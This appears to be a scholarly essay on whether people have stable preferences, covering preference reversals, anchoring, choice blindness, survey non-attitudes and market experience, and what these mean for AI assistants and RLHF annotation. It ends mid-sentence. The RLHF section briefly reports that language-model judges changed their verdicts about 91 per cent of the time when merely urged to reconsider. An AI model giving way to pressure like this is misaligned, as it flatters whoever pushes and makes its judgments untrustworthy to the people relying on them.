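Every method of working out what Alice wants starts from something she does or says. If two equally sensible ways of asking her produce opposite answers, an interpreter has to decide which answer, if either, is really hers. Psychologists have been collecting such pairs of answers for more than fifty years, usually to test procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of measuring a preference should give the same ranking of the options.

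### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

The best-known violations come from bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs like this one:

- The safe bet has a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- The risky bet has a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

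In one experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a risky one. The average values of the two bets could be nearly equal, such as $3.95 for the safe bet and $3.94 for the risky one. The students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Anyone with a single ranking of the bets should ask more for the one they chose. But 127 of the students priced the risky bet higher every time they had chosen the safe one.

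| Experiment | People | Stakes and type of price | Chose safe, then priced risky higher | Chose risky, then priced safe higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Imaginary, selling price | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Imaginary, buying price | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Real money, selling price | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for the odds, but not far enough. In the first experiment, the students priced risky bets $3.56 above their average value and safe bets 7 cents below it. At those rates, the risky bet above would sell for $7.50 and the safe one for $3.88. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare the chances of winning directly. Of the amounts at stake in the second experiment, only the prizes affected people's prices and only the possible losses affected their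 choices.

Could the reversals simply be careless mistakes? Suppose a share p of people truly prefer the safe bet, and people misreport their true preference at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of answers in which the safe bet comes out ahead both times, and d the share in which the risky bet does. Let b be the share in which people choose the safe bet and price the risky one higher, and c the share in which they do the opposite. Then, whatever the two error rates are,

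p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) ÷ ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment a was 0.085, b 0.425, c 0.031 and d 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so random slips could not have produced these answers, whatever share of students truly preferred the safe bet. Even if p were one half, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, and in all three experiments they were much too unequal for chance to explain. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either, since students who reversed had rated their original preference as strongly as students who didn't.

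Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview shows that a person's choices and prices can each be steady even when they conflict. Three times, the student chose a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points over one with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. He also priced each bet three times, putting the safe one at 400 points each time and the risky one at 500, 650 and 550. Someone who saw only his choices, or only his prices, would conclude that he had a settled preference.

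His case is a problem for uniqueness more than for stability. He reliably repeats each of two rankings, and nothing in his answers shows which is the real one. On Guala's view of preferences as dispositions, he has both. A robot that learned his θ from his choices would infer a different ranking from one that learned it from his prices, and more data of the same kind would only make each robot more confident.

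Someone could exploit this inconsistency by selling him the risky bet for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet he would rather play, and buying the safe bet back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer, and the cycle could start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven students whose preferences had reversed in the third experiment. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about a scheme like this one. The other two refused, insisting that both answers showed how they really felt.

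### Better incentives and easier comparisons

The obvious reply from economists was that students answering imaginary questions for psychologists have little reason to think hard. David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show this in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They listed thirteen reasons the effect might not matter for economics, including weak incentives, indifference and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists. They then designed their experiments to remove as many of these as they could.

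The reversals persisted when people played for real money. When people with nothing at stake chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the risky one 56 per cent of the time. With real money at stake, the figure was 70 per cent. The opposite reversal was rare in both groups, at 11 and 13 per cent. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found the usual pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, who were playing with their own money. These results make it hard to attribute the reversals to laziness, though the sums were still small compared with a salary or the price of a house.

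Experience with the bets makes people's choices and prices somewhat more consistent. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let people watch the lotteries being played before making any decisions. People who chose the safe bet then priced it higher, on average, than the risky one, and the usual reversals became less common, though they still outnumbered the opposite kind. Some economists go further and hold that people discover stable preferences through practice.

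People may also reverse their preferences because they price each bet on its own and forget about the other one. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, made the other bet easier or harder to remember during pricing. The rate of reversals didn't change in the way this explanation predicts.

A more promising explanation is that some comparisons are harder than others. A sure sum of money has more in common with a nearly certain bet than with a long shot, so people may find the long shot harder to price. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), some people named the sum of money they would find as good as a bet, while others named the chance of winning $24 they would find equally good. The paper also reports the same pattern of reversals for payments at different dates, which disappeared when the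 researchers changed what people compared the payments with.

On this account, people could still have a single set of preferences and make larger, lopsided errors when a comparison is difficult. The same results count against simpler noise theories, on which people's most common choice should agree with their typical valuation. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes the classic test as comparing how often people reverse in each direction. A lopsided result shows that at least one way of asking is biased, but not which one. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* estimates people's preferences from their direct choices. This is a reasonable place to start, but it relies on the kind of assumption about the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour.

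### Prices that begin with a social security number

Both of the student's rankings of the bets at least depended on things he might care about, such as the prize and the chance of winning it. In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested the effect of a number that had no bearing on what was being valued. They showed 55 business students a set of ordinary products and asked them to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for that number of dollars, and then named the most they would pay for it. The students had a reason to be truthful, because a random procedure could turn their answers into real purchases.

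| Average price offered | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as students with low ones. Yet more than 95 per cent of students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the worse. This consistency is the "coherent" part of coherent arbitrariness. The first price a person gives may depend on an irrelevant number, but later prices are sensible relative to the first.

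Each student's prices look reasonable on their own. The students seem to have preferred the rare wine before anyone asked, but they don't seem to have had an exact price that each wine was worth to them. An assistant with this sort of evidence could safely pick the rare wine when both bottles cost the same. The evidence would help much less in deciding whether to buy the rare wine for $20, because the average student with a low number would turn it down at that price and the average student with a high number would buy it.

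It is unclear how much the exchange rate moves. Each average in the table comes from only eleven students. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) and found very weak effects with common goods and none with simple lotteries.

Ariely and colleagues had also asked people how much they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. People who had first considered an offer of 50 cents wanted about 60 cents, and those who had first considered 10 cents wanted about 40. This seemed a cleaner test, since an annoying noise has no market price for people to remember. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014) and found a smaller effect, which they couldn't statistically distinguish from zero.

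Maniadis and colleagues also explain why nobody should rely too heavily on one striking result. Suppose that one in ten of the surprising effects researchers look for is real, and that a study detects an effect 80 per cent of the time when there is one and 5 per cent of the time when there isn't. Out of 1,000 studies, 80 will find a real effect and 45 will report one that doesn't exist, so a positive result is correct only 64 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, the preference reversals are somewhat more credible because hostile researchers reproduced them. For prices, the evidence supports the claim that an irrelevant number can sometimes shift what people will pay, but the threefold differences were probably unusual.

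### Choices that people don't notice losing

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would notice if they received the option they had turned down. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), an experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, sometimes by praising features that the face they had picked didn't have. Johansson and Hall named the effect choice blindness.

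*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes later versions that used moral and political questions. People noticed more of those swaps, between a third and a half, but many still defended the opposite of an opinion they had just given. Wu also describes an older experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

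The stockings are the clearest case of a choice made without an earlier preference, because the pairs were identical. Choice blindness is harder to interpret. A man who doesn't notice that he has the wrong photograph may have had no real preference, or he may have had a slight one and forgotten the face. The swap mainly tests whether people can keep track of their choices and report the reasons for them. An experimenter would have to offer the same pair again, without a swap, to find out whether the first choice was arbitrary.

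Wu reports follow-up experiments that bear more directly on the preferences themselves. People who had unknowingly accepted a swapped face tended to favour it in later choices, and reversing people's answers on a political questionnaire shifted how they intended to vote. A false belief about their own preferences seems to have changed those preferences.

Such changes don't always last. Simon (2008) studied how people's preferences shift to support a decision while they are making it. The shifts had vanished a week later in one experiment and within fifteen minutes in another. Simon interprets this as evidence that people build preferences to serve the decision at hand. But the preferences returned to their earlier level, which suggests that something more stable underlies them.

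### Survey answers without opinions

Political scientists encountered this problem earlier, when they asked the same people the same questions in successive years. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse found that people's answers on many policy issues were only weakly related from one interview to the next. Answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, though they should have agreed less if people had been gradually changing their minds. On a question about the government's role in electric power and housing, Converse concluded that a small group had firm opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random. An answer with no opinion behind it became known as a non-attitude.

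If 20 per cent of people have a firm view and the rest toss a coin, 60 per cent will give the same answer twice, however long the gap. If everyone instead has a steady leaning and answers in line with it 70 per cent of the time, the share is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent, and it doesn't fall over time either. Christopher Achen raised this kind of objection in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), blaming much of the instability on vague questions. After he corrected for this, people's underlying attitudes looked much steadier. Unstable answers are therefore weak evidence against a stable preference unless the question is a good one.

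John Zaller offered a third possibility in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). On his account, most people hold a mixture of considerations for and against an issue rather than a single attitude to it. When an interviewer asks, they answer from whichever considerations come to mind. Suppose seven of the ten things Alice might think of favour a new railway, and she answers from the first one that occurs to her. If each is equally likely to come first, she will say yes 70 per cent of the time. If the interviewer has just mentioned taxes, she may well say no.

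In Zaller's model, the mixture is a determinate fact about Alice, but she has no one true answer. An assistant could learn that she says yes 70 per cent of the time. It would be wrong to conclude, as a robot in the office-supplies game would, that there is a 70 per cent chance she is really in favour.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that this kind of variation can be informative. Someone who picks one answer in three-quarters of contexts may have a weak preference for it, which a machine can reasonably learn from. But Ghafouri and colleagues want to distinguish such people from those who have no preference, and from those whose answers depend on something the machine should ignore, such as which option came first.

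### People who rate AI outputs

RLHF depends on this sort of judgment from people called annotators, often about subjects they may never have thought about. Two papers from 2026 report tests for the classic effects in annotators.

Wu tested for choice blindness in the standard task of picking the better of two AI replies. Fifty people recruited online each did this for twenty conversations. On four of the twenty trials, the next page labelled the reply they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to object in 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of the four. One person had chosen an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The swapped reply described Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised it for being specific and accurate.

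The reasons people gave are more revealing than the 91 per cent:

| What the person wrote after a swap | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this wasn't their choice | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the reply they had originally picked | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped reply | 21.0% |
| Gave only vague praise | 35.5% |

In about a third of the swaps, people didn't notice the swap but defended their original choice, which suggests that their first judgment persisted. They clearly adopted the wrong reply in only about a fifth. The page showed just one reply, so nobody could compare it with the other, and some people who said nothing may have suspected an error. Language models sorted the explanations, though Wu's team checked the sorting by hand. As with the faces, nobody judged the same pair twice, a test Wu lists as future work.

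The 91 per cent is not an error rate for RLHF data, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the replies and the system records what the person picked. A better warning sign is that Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for these conversations only 56.1 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. Unstable preferences could explain this, but so could stable preferences that differ from person to person.

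Wu then examined how unstable labels would affect a reward model, the part of an RLHF system that learns to score replies from people's choices, by deliberately reversing some of the labels in a set of about 160,000 comparisons. Reversing 16 per cent of the labels halved the gap between a small model's scores for better and worse replies. For a larger model, it took 33 per cent. The usual accuracy measure barely reflected the early damage, falling by less than one percentage point for the small model when a tenth of the labels were reversed. Reversing the closest 30 per cent of comparisons nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the clearest 30 per cent left most of it intact. Close comparisons are also the ones in which a person's preference is most likely to depend on how somebody asks.

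Using language models as judges didn't solve the problem. Wu tested fifteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, by calmly and falsely telling them that they had picked the other reply. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu urged the models to reconsider without misstating their choice, the typical model changed its choice about 91 per cent of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets where people score AI outputs or requests from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the same person had scored two very similar items 15 or more points apart. In PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, or about 20 per cent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 pairs were inconsistent, or about 36 per cent.

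Nearly all the inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of the 136 also had identical replies. In the other 71, the person may have liked one reply better than the other. An appendix reports that 54.9 per cent of a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. PRISM participants often scored several models' replies to the same message side by side. If the larger pool includes those replies, much of the apparent inconsistency is people preferring one reply to another.

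Requiring the same prompt, reply and model leaves 44 inconsistent pairs, which Ghafouri and colleagues sorted into four categories:

| Category | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference to report | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: put together on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
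| Measurement artefact: confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that just repeated the question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person scored 63 and 85 |

The categories are useful because they call for different treatment. A designer should throw out a non-attitude, rewrite a confusing question, and interpret a constructed preference with its context in mind. Sorting real answers into these categories is much less certain, because the researchers couldn't see what annotators were thinking and judged partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 pairs about greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes largely for that reason. Three of the pairs also come from one person's three scores for "Hello". And since the researchers examined only inconsistent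 answers, the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are overall.

PluriHarms allows a closer look at wording, but its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, the researchers themselves judged one request more harmful than the other, so a gap in scores is no surprise. These four pairs account for roughly two-thirds of the 240 inconsistencies. The other three pairs make the same request in different words:

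| Subject of both requests | Average harm scores | People whose two scores differed by over 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person gave the two reactor requests scores of 100 and 0. The average score also fell by about 15 points between the two versions, so the wording seems to have pushed people in one direction, unless they thought the requests really differed. Many people gave the two security requests very different scores, but the averages almost match, which looks more like unsteady judgment than a wording effect with a consistent direction. In a small additional survey, two of the fifteen participants (about 13 per cent) gave inconsistent scores to reworded items.

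In their most alarming result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five annotators, and the appendix describing it counts 17 changed prompts. They also say that filtering moves average harm scores by 13.2 points, but that is the gap between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

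This test also measures inconsistency differently from the earlier ones. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as animal cruelty, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who gives a mild request 20 and a vicious one 95 will look inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores next week. Filtering out such people might remove careful judges along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

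Consistency checks miss cases where annotators interpret the same question differently. Asked to pick the more "helpful" reply, one annotator may look for information and another for emotional support. Each could have a real preference and give perfectly repeatable answers. The designer would be wrong to treat these as answers to the same question.

### What Slovic concluded

In 1990, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared three views of preference to three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, like someone reporting a real preference with occasional errors. The second calls them as they are, like someone who knows their preferences as directly as the multiplication table. The third says pitches are nothing until he calls them, like someone who forms a preference only when asked. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence on preference reversals favoured the third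 view.

In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) drew the same lesson from two decades of research. He argued that people often construct their preferences when asked about them, rather than simply revealing preferences they already had. He also asked in what sense preferences exist if different procedures for eliciting them lead to different orderings.

The word "often" matters because the experiments don't all fit the third umpire equally well. The stockings, and perhaps the scores for "Hello", fit him well. The wines fit him only on price, because the students agreed about which bottle was better. Slovic was also writing about the questions psychologists had chosen to ask, which were mostly unfamiliar. Few people have priced a gamble, chosen between strangers' faces or scored a chatbot's reply. In Converse's surveys, people's loyalty to a political party was far steadier than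 their views on policy. Even so, an assistant would mostly need to ask about unfamiliar matters, since it could handle many familiar ones by doing what the person usually does.

The reversals have persisted when people were paid, so hypothetical questions can't be the only cause. But the most anyone could win in Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment was $8, and nobody has run a similar test on people choosing a spouse or a career. People might think harder about those decisions and form firmer preferences, but they also make them so rarely that they may have even less of a ready-made preference.

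Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately paired bets with almost equal average values, because those pairs were the most likely to reverse. Their results show that the form of a question can change which option someone prefers when the two are already close, but give no reason to think it could make anyone prefer a $4 prize to a $400 one at the same odds. Similarly, Alice, whose weight on money could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, might choose law or philosophy depending on how she is asked, but she would still take the law job with an extra $1,000 over the same job without it.

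## Whether experience or reflection uncovers a stable preference

Alice has never worked as a lawyer or a philosopher, and which career she says she prefers depends on how she is asked. Her answers may vary only because the question is new to her, and she may have a settled preference that a few years in each job would reveal. Or her real preference may be the one she would reach by thinking it through with all the facts. In either case, an assistant would have a fixed preference to learn about, even though her answers change.

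### What people learn from trading

Plott, whose experiments with Grether had failed to eliminate preference reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, quotes Plott's 1996 statement of it. According to the hypothesis, everyone has coherent preferences, but people facing an unfamiliar task are prone to many kinds of bias. With enough practice and enough at stake, they make considered choices that reflect their stable underlying preferences. If this is right, the odd answers psychologists collect are mistakes caused by inexperience.

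Even the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote, in their 1979 paper on how people actually choose between gambles, that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them. Sugden points out that the paper gives no evidence for this and suspects they included the remark to make a radical paper acceptable to economists.

Markets are a natural place to test the hypothesis, because traders get plenty of practice with their own money. The usual test case is the endowment effect, in which people want more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, studied it among people who trade sports memorabilia. He gave each person one of two collectibles at random and offered to exchange it for the other. Without an endowment effect, about half should swap, whatever the split of tastes. If 70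 per cent of people prefer the first item, for example, 70 per cent of those holding the second should swap, and 30 per cent of those holding the first. About 45 per cent of dealers swapped, but only about 23 per cent of ordinary collectors. List also checked whether people free of the effect are more likely to become regular traders, and concluded that experience itself accounts for much of the difference.

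Experience did less in a much larger market. When too many people apply for shares in a company about to list in India, the rules often require a lottery. Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2017), in *Endowment Effects in the Field*, followed 1.5 million investors who entered these lotteries. Losers got their money back, and everyone could buy or sell once trading began, so winners and losers should soon have been about equally likely to hold the stock. At the end of the first month, 62.4 per cent of winners held it and 1 per cent of losers did. Laziness doesn't seem to explain the gap, which was still large among people who made more than thirty trades a month. Winners were also more likely to buy extra shares than losers were to buy any. The gap shrank with experience but didn't close. Winners who had received shares in more than thirty earlier offerings still held 27 per cent of their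 allotment after a month, against 7 per cent for losers.

The endowment effect may disappear because traders get used to trading, rather than because they discover what they like. In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, Engelmann and Hollard (2010) distinguish uncertainty about which item one wants from uncertainty about trading, such as fear of a bad deal, and argue that the second matters more. On that account, List's dealers had much the same tastes as before.

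### Why a market can miss most people's mistakes

Preference reversals are the harder test, because they concern which option a person prefers and not just the price they put on it. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had 175 students trade two bets in small groups. One bet gave a 19 per cent chance of £18 and the other an 81 per cent chance of £4. The students bought and sold each bet in six rounds of auctions, saw the market price after every round, and finally chose between them.

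The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, as Plott would expect. By the sixth round, it was no longer statistically detectable in market prices. The reversals hardly changed:

| Prices compared with the final choice | Chose the likelier bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the likelier bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 students | 10 students |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
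| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

The students had only six rounds in an hour and did not play out the bets between rounds, so they learned about prices but not about what winning or losing was like. A defender of Plott could fairly ask for more practice. But Loomes and colleagues also suggest that more practice of this kind might not help, because a market corrects a mistake only if the mistake costs something.

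Suppose a mug is really worth £4 to Alice and she bids £6 in an auction where buyers pay the market price instead of their own bid. If the market price is £5, she loses £1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If it is £3, she gets the mug for less than it is worth to her, and if it is £7, she doesn't buy it. Either way, she has no reason to think she bid too much. She gets a useful lesson only when the price falls between her bid and her true value. Over time, this should correct the bids of people close to the market price and leave other people's bids unchanged, so the price could be free of anomalies while most people's bids are not. That may satisfy an economist who studies prices, but not an assistant that needs to know what the mug is worth to Alice.

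Bids can also converge without people discovering a stable preference. Loomes and colleagues review evidence for an effect they call shaping, in which people move their valuations towards prices they have just seen, even when those prices carry no information about what the item is worth to them. An observer might mistake this convergence for discovery, though the same people could have settled on different bids if the first few prices had been different.

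People quickly become consistent when inconsistency costs them money. Loomes and colleagues describe experiments from 1990 in which Chu and Chu put students through cycles of trades that lost them money whenever their choices between bets were inconsistent with the prices they put on them. The students became consistent and stayed that way when they saw new bets. In a later study by Cherry and colleagues, the consistency carried over even to imaginary gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mostly adjusted by lowering their price for the long shot, which is some evidence that their choices were closer to what they wanted than their prices were. But any consistent ranking would have stopped the losses, so becoming consistent doesn't show that they found a ranking they already had.

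Kahneman objected to Plott's hypothesis on methodological grounds, comparing it to a theory of eyesight that explains only illusions and treats accurate vision as needing no explanation. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. If preferences work like this, the process that produces a person's considered choices also produces their strange ones, so nobody can find the person's true preference just by removing psychological effects from their choices.

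### Dispositions that exist before the choice

In 2008, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson accepted that people construct many of their answers, but thought that researchers had exaggerated this by asking about unfamiliar trade-offs that are hard to judge in absolute terms. He argued that people also have inherent preferences, which are stable components or dispositions that exist in a person long before anything tests them. In his view, these matter most when someone experiences the thing itself. For example, many people liked the Nintendo Wii straight away, although they could not have had a view on motion-sensing game controllers before encountering one.

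In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift agree with most of this but think the stable part is more general than a preference for a product. Before the Wii, people already liked lifelike games. A child who has never eaten chocolate may be disposed to like sweet things. These dispositions explain why people's rankings can be steady while the trade-offs they accept vary. Almost everybody wants a faster computer, but how much an extra processor core is worth to them may depend on which other machines are on the shelf.

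In one well-known effect from the experiments on constructed preferences, adding an option that is plainly worse than A, but not plainly worse than B, makes more people choose A. Kivetz and colleagues also point out that this works only on people who already see that the added option is worse than A, so it would not affect someone with no stable preferences at all.

It is hard to tell which part of a choice was there beforehand, and Kivetz and colleagues admit that this is currently hard to test. Simonson's pillow may have activated a dormant preference, or something in the shop that he didn't notice may have created a new one. In *Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson, Bettman, Luce and Payne object that "inherent" is unclear and that constructed preferences can also be stable. Someone who constructs an answer from the same materials each time will keep getting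 the same answer.

A formula by Tversky and Simonson, which Kivetz and colleagues reproduce, makes the problem more exact. The value of an option x in a set of alternatives S is

V(x, S) = v(x) + k × g(x, S)

where v(x) is the stable value of the option, g(x, S) is the effect of the context, and k measures how much context matters. Suppose the same idea applies to Alice's conversations. After talking about salaries, she values law at 7 and philosophy at 5. After talking about Monday mornings, she values law at 5 and philosophy at 7. Perhaps both careers have a stable value of 6, and each conversation pushes her by 1 in either direction. Or perhaps law is stably worth 7 and philosophy 5, and Monday mornings distort her judgment by 2. The two accounts predict the same answers. Researchers can estimate the stable part if they assume a particular form for the effect of context, or decide that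 some context is neutral, but her answers don't supply that assumption.

### How steady people are over the years

Psychologists and economists have looked hardest for a lasting preference in people's attitudes to risk. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave people 39 measures of risk-taking and found a general, stable factor behind them, somewhat like general intelligence. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. People's reports of their attitude to risk, or of how often they took risks, were more stable over time than their behaviour in experimental tasks. Stability also varied with age and the kind of risk. However, different measures of risk preference agreed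 poorly with each other, so it is doubtful that they all measure the same thing.

These results count against the view that people have nothing stable to report. A person who calls herself cautious will probably say so again in a few years. But this stability usually means only that people keep their places relative to one another. If everybody became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation between old and new answers would be perfect, even though many people would now turn down a gamble they used to accept. The answer to a general question about caution also averages over many situations, so it can be stable even if no particular choice is. An assistant that knows Alice is more cautious than most people still doesn't know whether she would give up a safe job for a philosophy course.

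Ghafouri and colleagues list four marks of a genuine preference: it lasts, survives rewording, predicts what the person does, and fits with their related attitudes. Self-reported attitudes to risk are fairly stable over time, but the poor agreement between measures suggests that they do worse at predicting behaviour and fitting with related attitudes. Rewording is less of a problem than the most striking experiments might suggest. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, people's scores for differently worded versions of the same request were within 15 points of each other 70.8 per cent of the time.

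Measuring preferences more often reveals more change in them. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports daily measurements of risk aversion and patience among 2,266 people during 2020. Both changed from day to day, partly in step with the change in the number of Covid patients in the country's hospitals. Both had looked stable in comparisons between whole waves of the survey.

### Which context an assistant should serve

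A preference that rises and falls with hospital admissions follows a rule, and that rule can be a determinate fact. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker held an extreme version of this view. As *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* explains, they argued that economists should never explain a change in behaviour by a change in taste. In their view, people's underlying preferences stay the same, and differences in what they buy come from differences in prices, incomes and other circumstances.

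This works well when the context changes what a person gets. Someone who wants an umbrella only on wet days has the same preference every day, which is to stay dry, and a ranking of complete futures of the kind Russell describes could include the weather. Much of the daily movement in 2020 may have been like this, because the same risk is worse when the hospitals are full.

Treating a preference as dependent on context works badly when the context is only how someone asks the question. One could still write Alice's preference as a rule, such as "law after talking about salaries, philosophy after talking about Monday mornings", and that rule might be exact and might have existed before anyone asked her. But she will have one career, and it will last long after the conversation ends. An assistant that knows the rule perfectly still has to pick a context, and the assistant may be the one that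 starts the conversation. Including the conversation in the description of each outcome would keep her ranking consistent, because "law after talking about salaries" and "law after talking about Mondays" would be different options. But this would imply that she cares which conversation came before her choice, and she probably doesn't.

Kahneman thought that people could often choose the context themselves. In a 2015 email exchange that Sugden published, he wrote that people feel some of their choices fit their "true self" better than others, and that most would rather answer when calm, with time to reflect and with the question framed broadly. His example was a pair of questions about a theatre ticket. In one, people imagine losing the ticket on the way and decide whether to buy another. In the other, they imagine losing the same amount in cash and decide whether to buy a ticket at all. People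 who answered the lost-ticket question first often refused to buy, then changed their minds after the lost-cash question. People who answered in the other order chose to buy both times. Both groups seemed to regard the lost-cash question as the better guide to what they wanted.

Other cases didn't resolve this way. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, people's choice between two programmes against a disease depends on whether the outcomes are given as lives saved or lives lost. When Kahneman showed people that their answers conflicted, they were dumbfounded. Neither version seemed to them more revealing than the other, and Kahneman wrote that "preference is gone".

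Both observations were informal, so they are weak evidence of how common each kind of case is. The proposal is still more careful than Plott's, because it allows a person to have a true preference about theatre tickets and none about the programmes. Sugden objects that Kahneman still assumes a stable preference, only now it is a preference about contexts. If Alice's view about which context suits her best also depends on when somebody asks, then her choice of context doesn't reveal a stable preference either. Sugden doubts that people think about their true selves as consistently as Kahneman supposed.

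### What a better-informed Alice would want

Philosophers have described the best context much more ambitiously, defining an idealised preference as what a person would want under improved conditions, usually with full information, clear thinking and plenty of time. Peter Railton gave one of the standard versions in two 1986 papers, *Facts and Values* and *Moral Realism*. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed version of him, Lonnie-Plus, would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want the actual Lonnie to want, not what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself, since Lonnie-Plus may not be thirsty.

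Railton was defining what is good for a person, but his account appeals to anyone looking for a determinate target. What Lonnie-Plus would advise depends on the state of the real Lonnie's body and on his wish to feel better, both of which exist now. David Lewis proposed something similar in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). For him, to value a thing is to want to want it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it, however strong the craving. A thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible.

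In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to machines. He wanted a powerful AI to serve humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which he described as our wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who understands that Fred wants the diamond gives him box B. In harder cases, the machine has to work out how people would develop over a long period, both together and separately. It acts only where the results agree.

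Nobody needs a theory of idealisation to see what Fred and Lonnie want. Each has a clear goal and a false belief about how to reach it. The trouble starts with people like Alice, who may lack a clear goal. For her, the proposal needs four things to be true:

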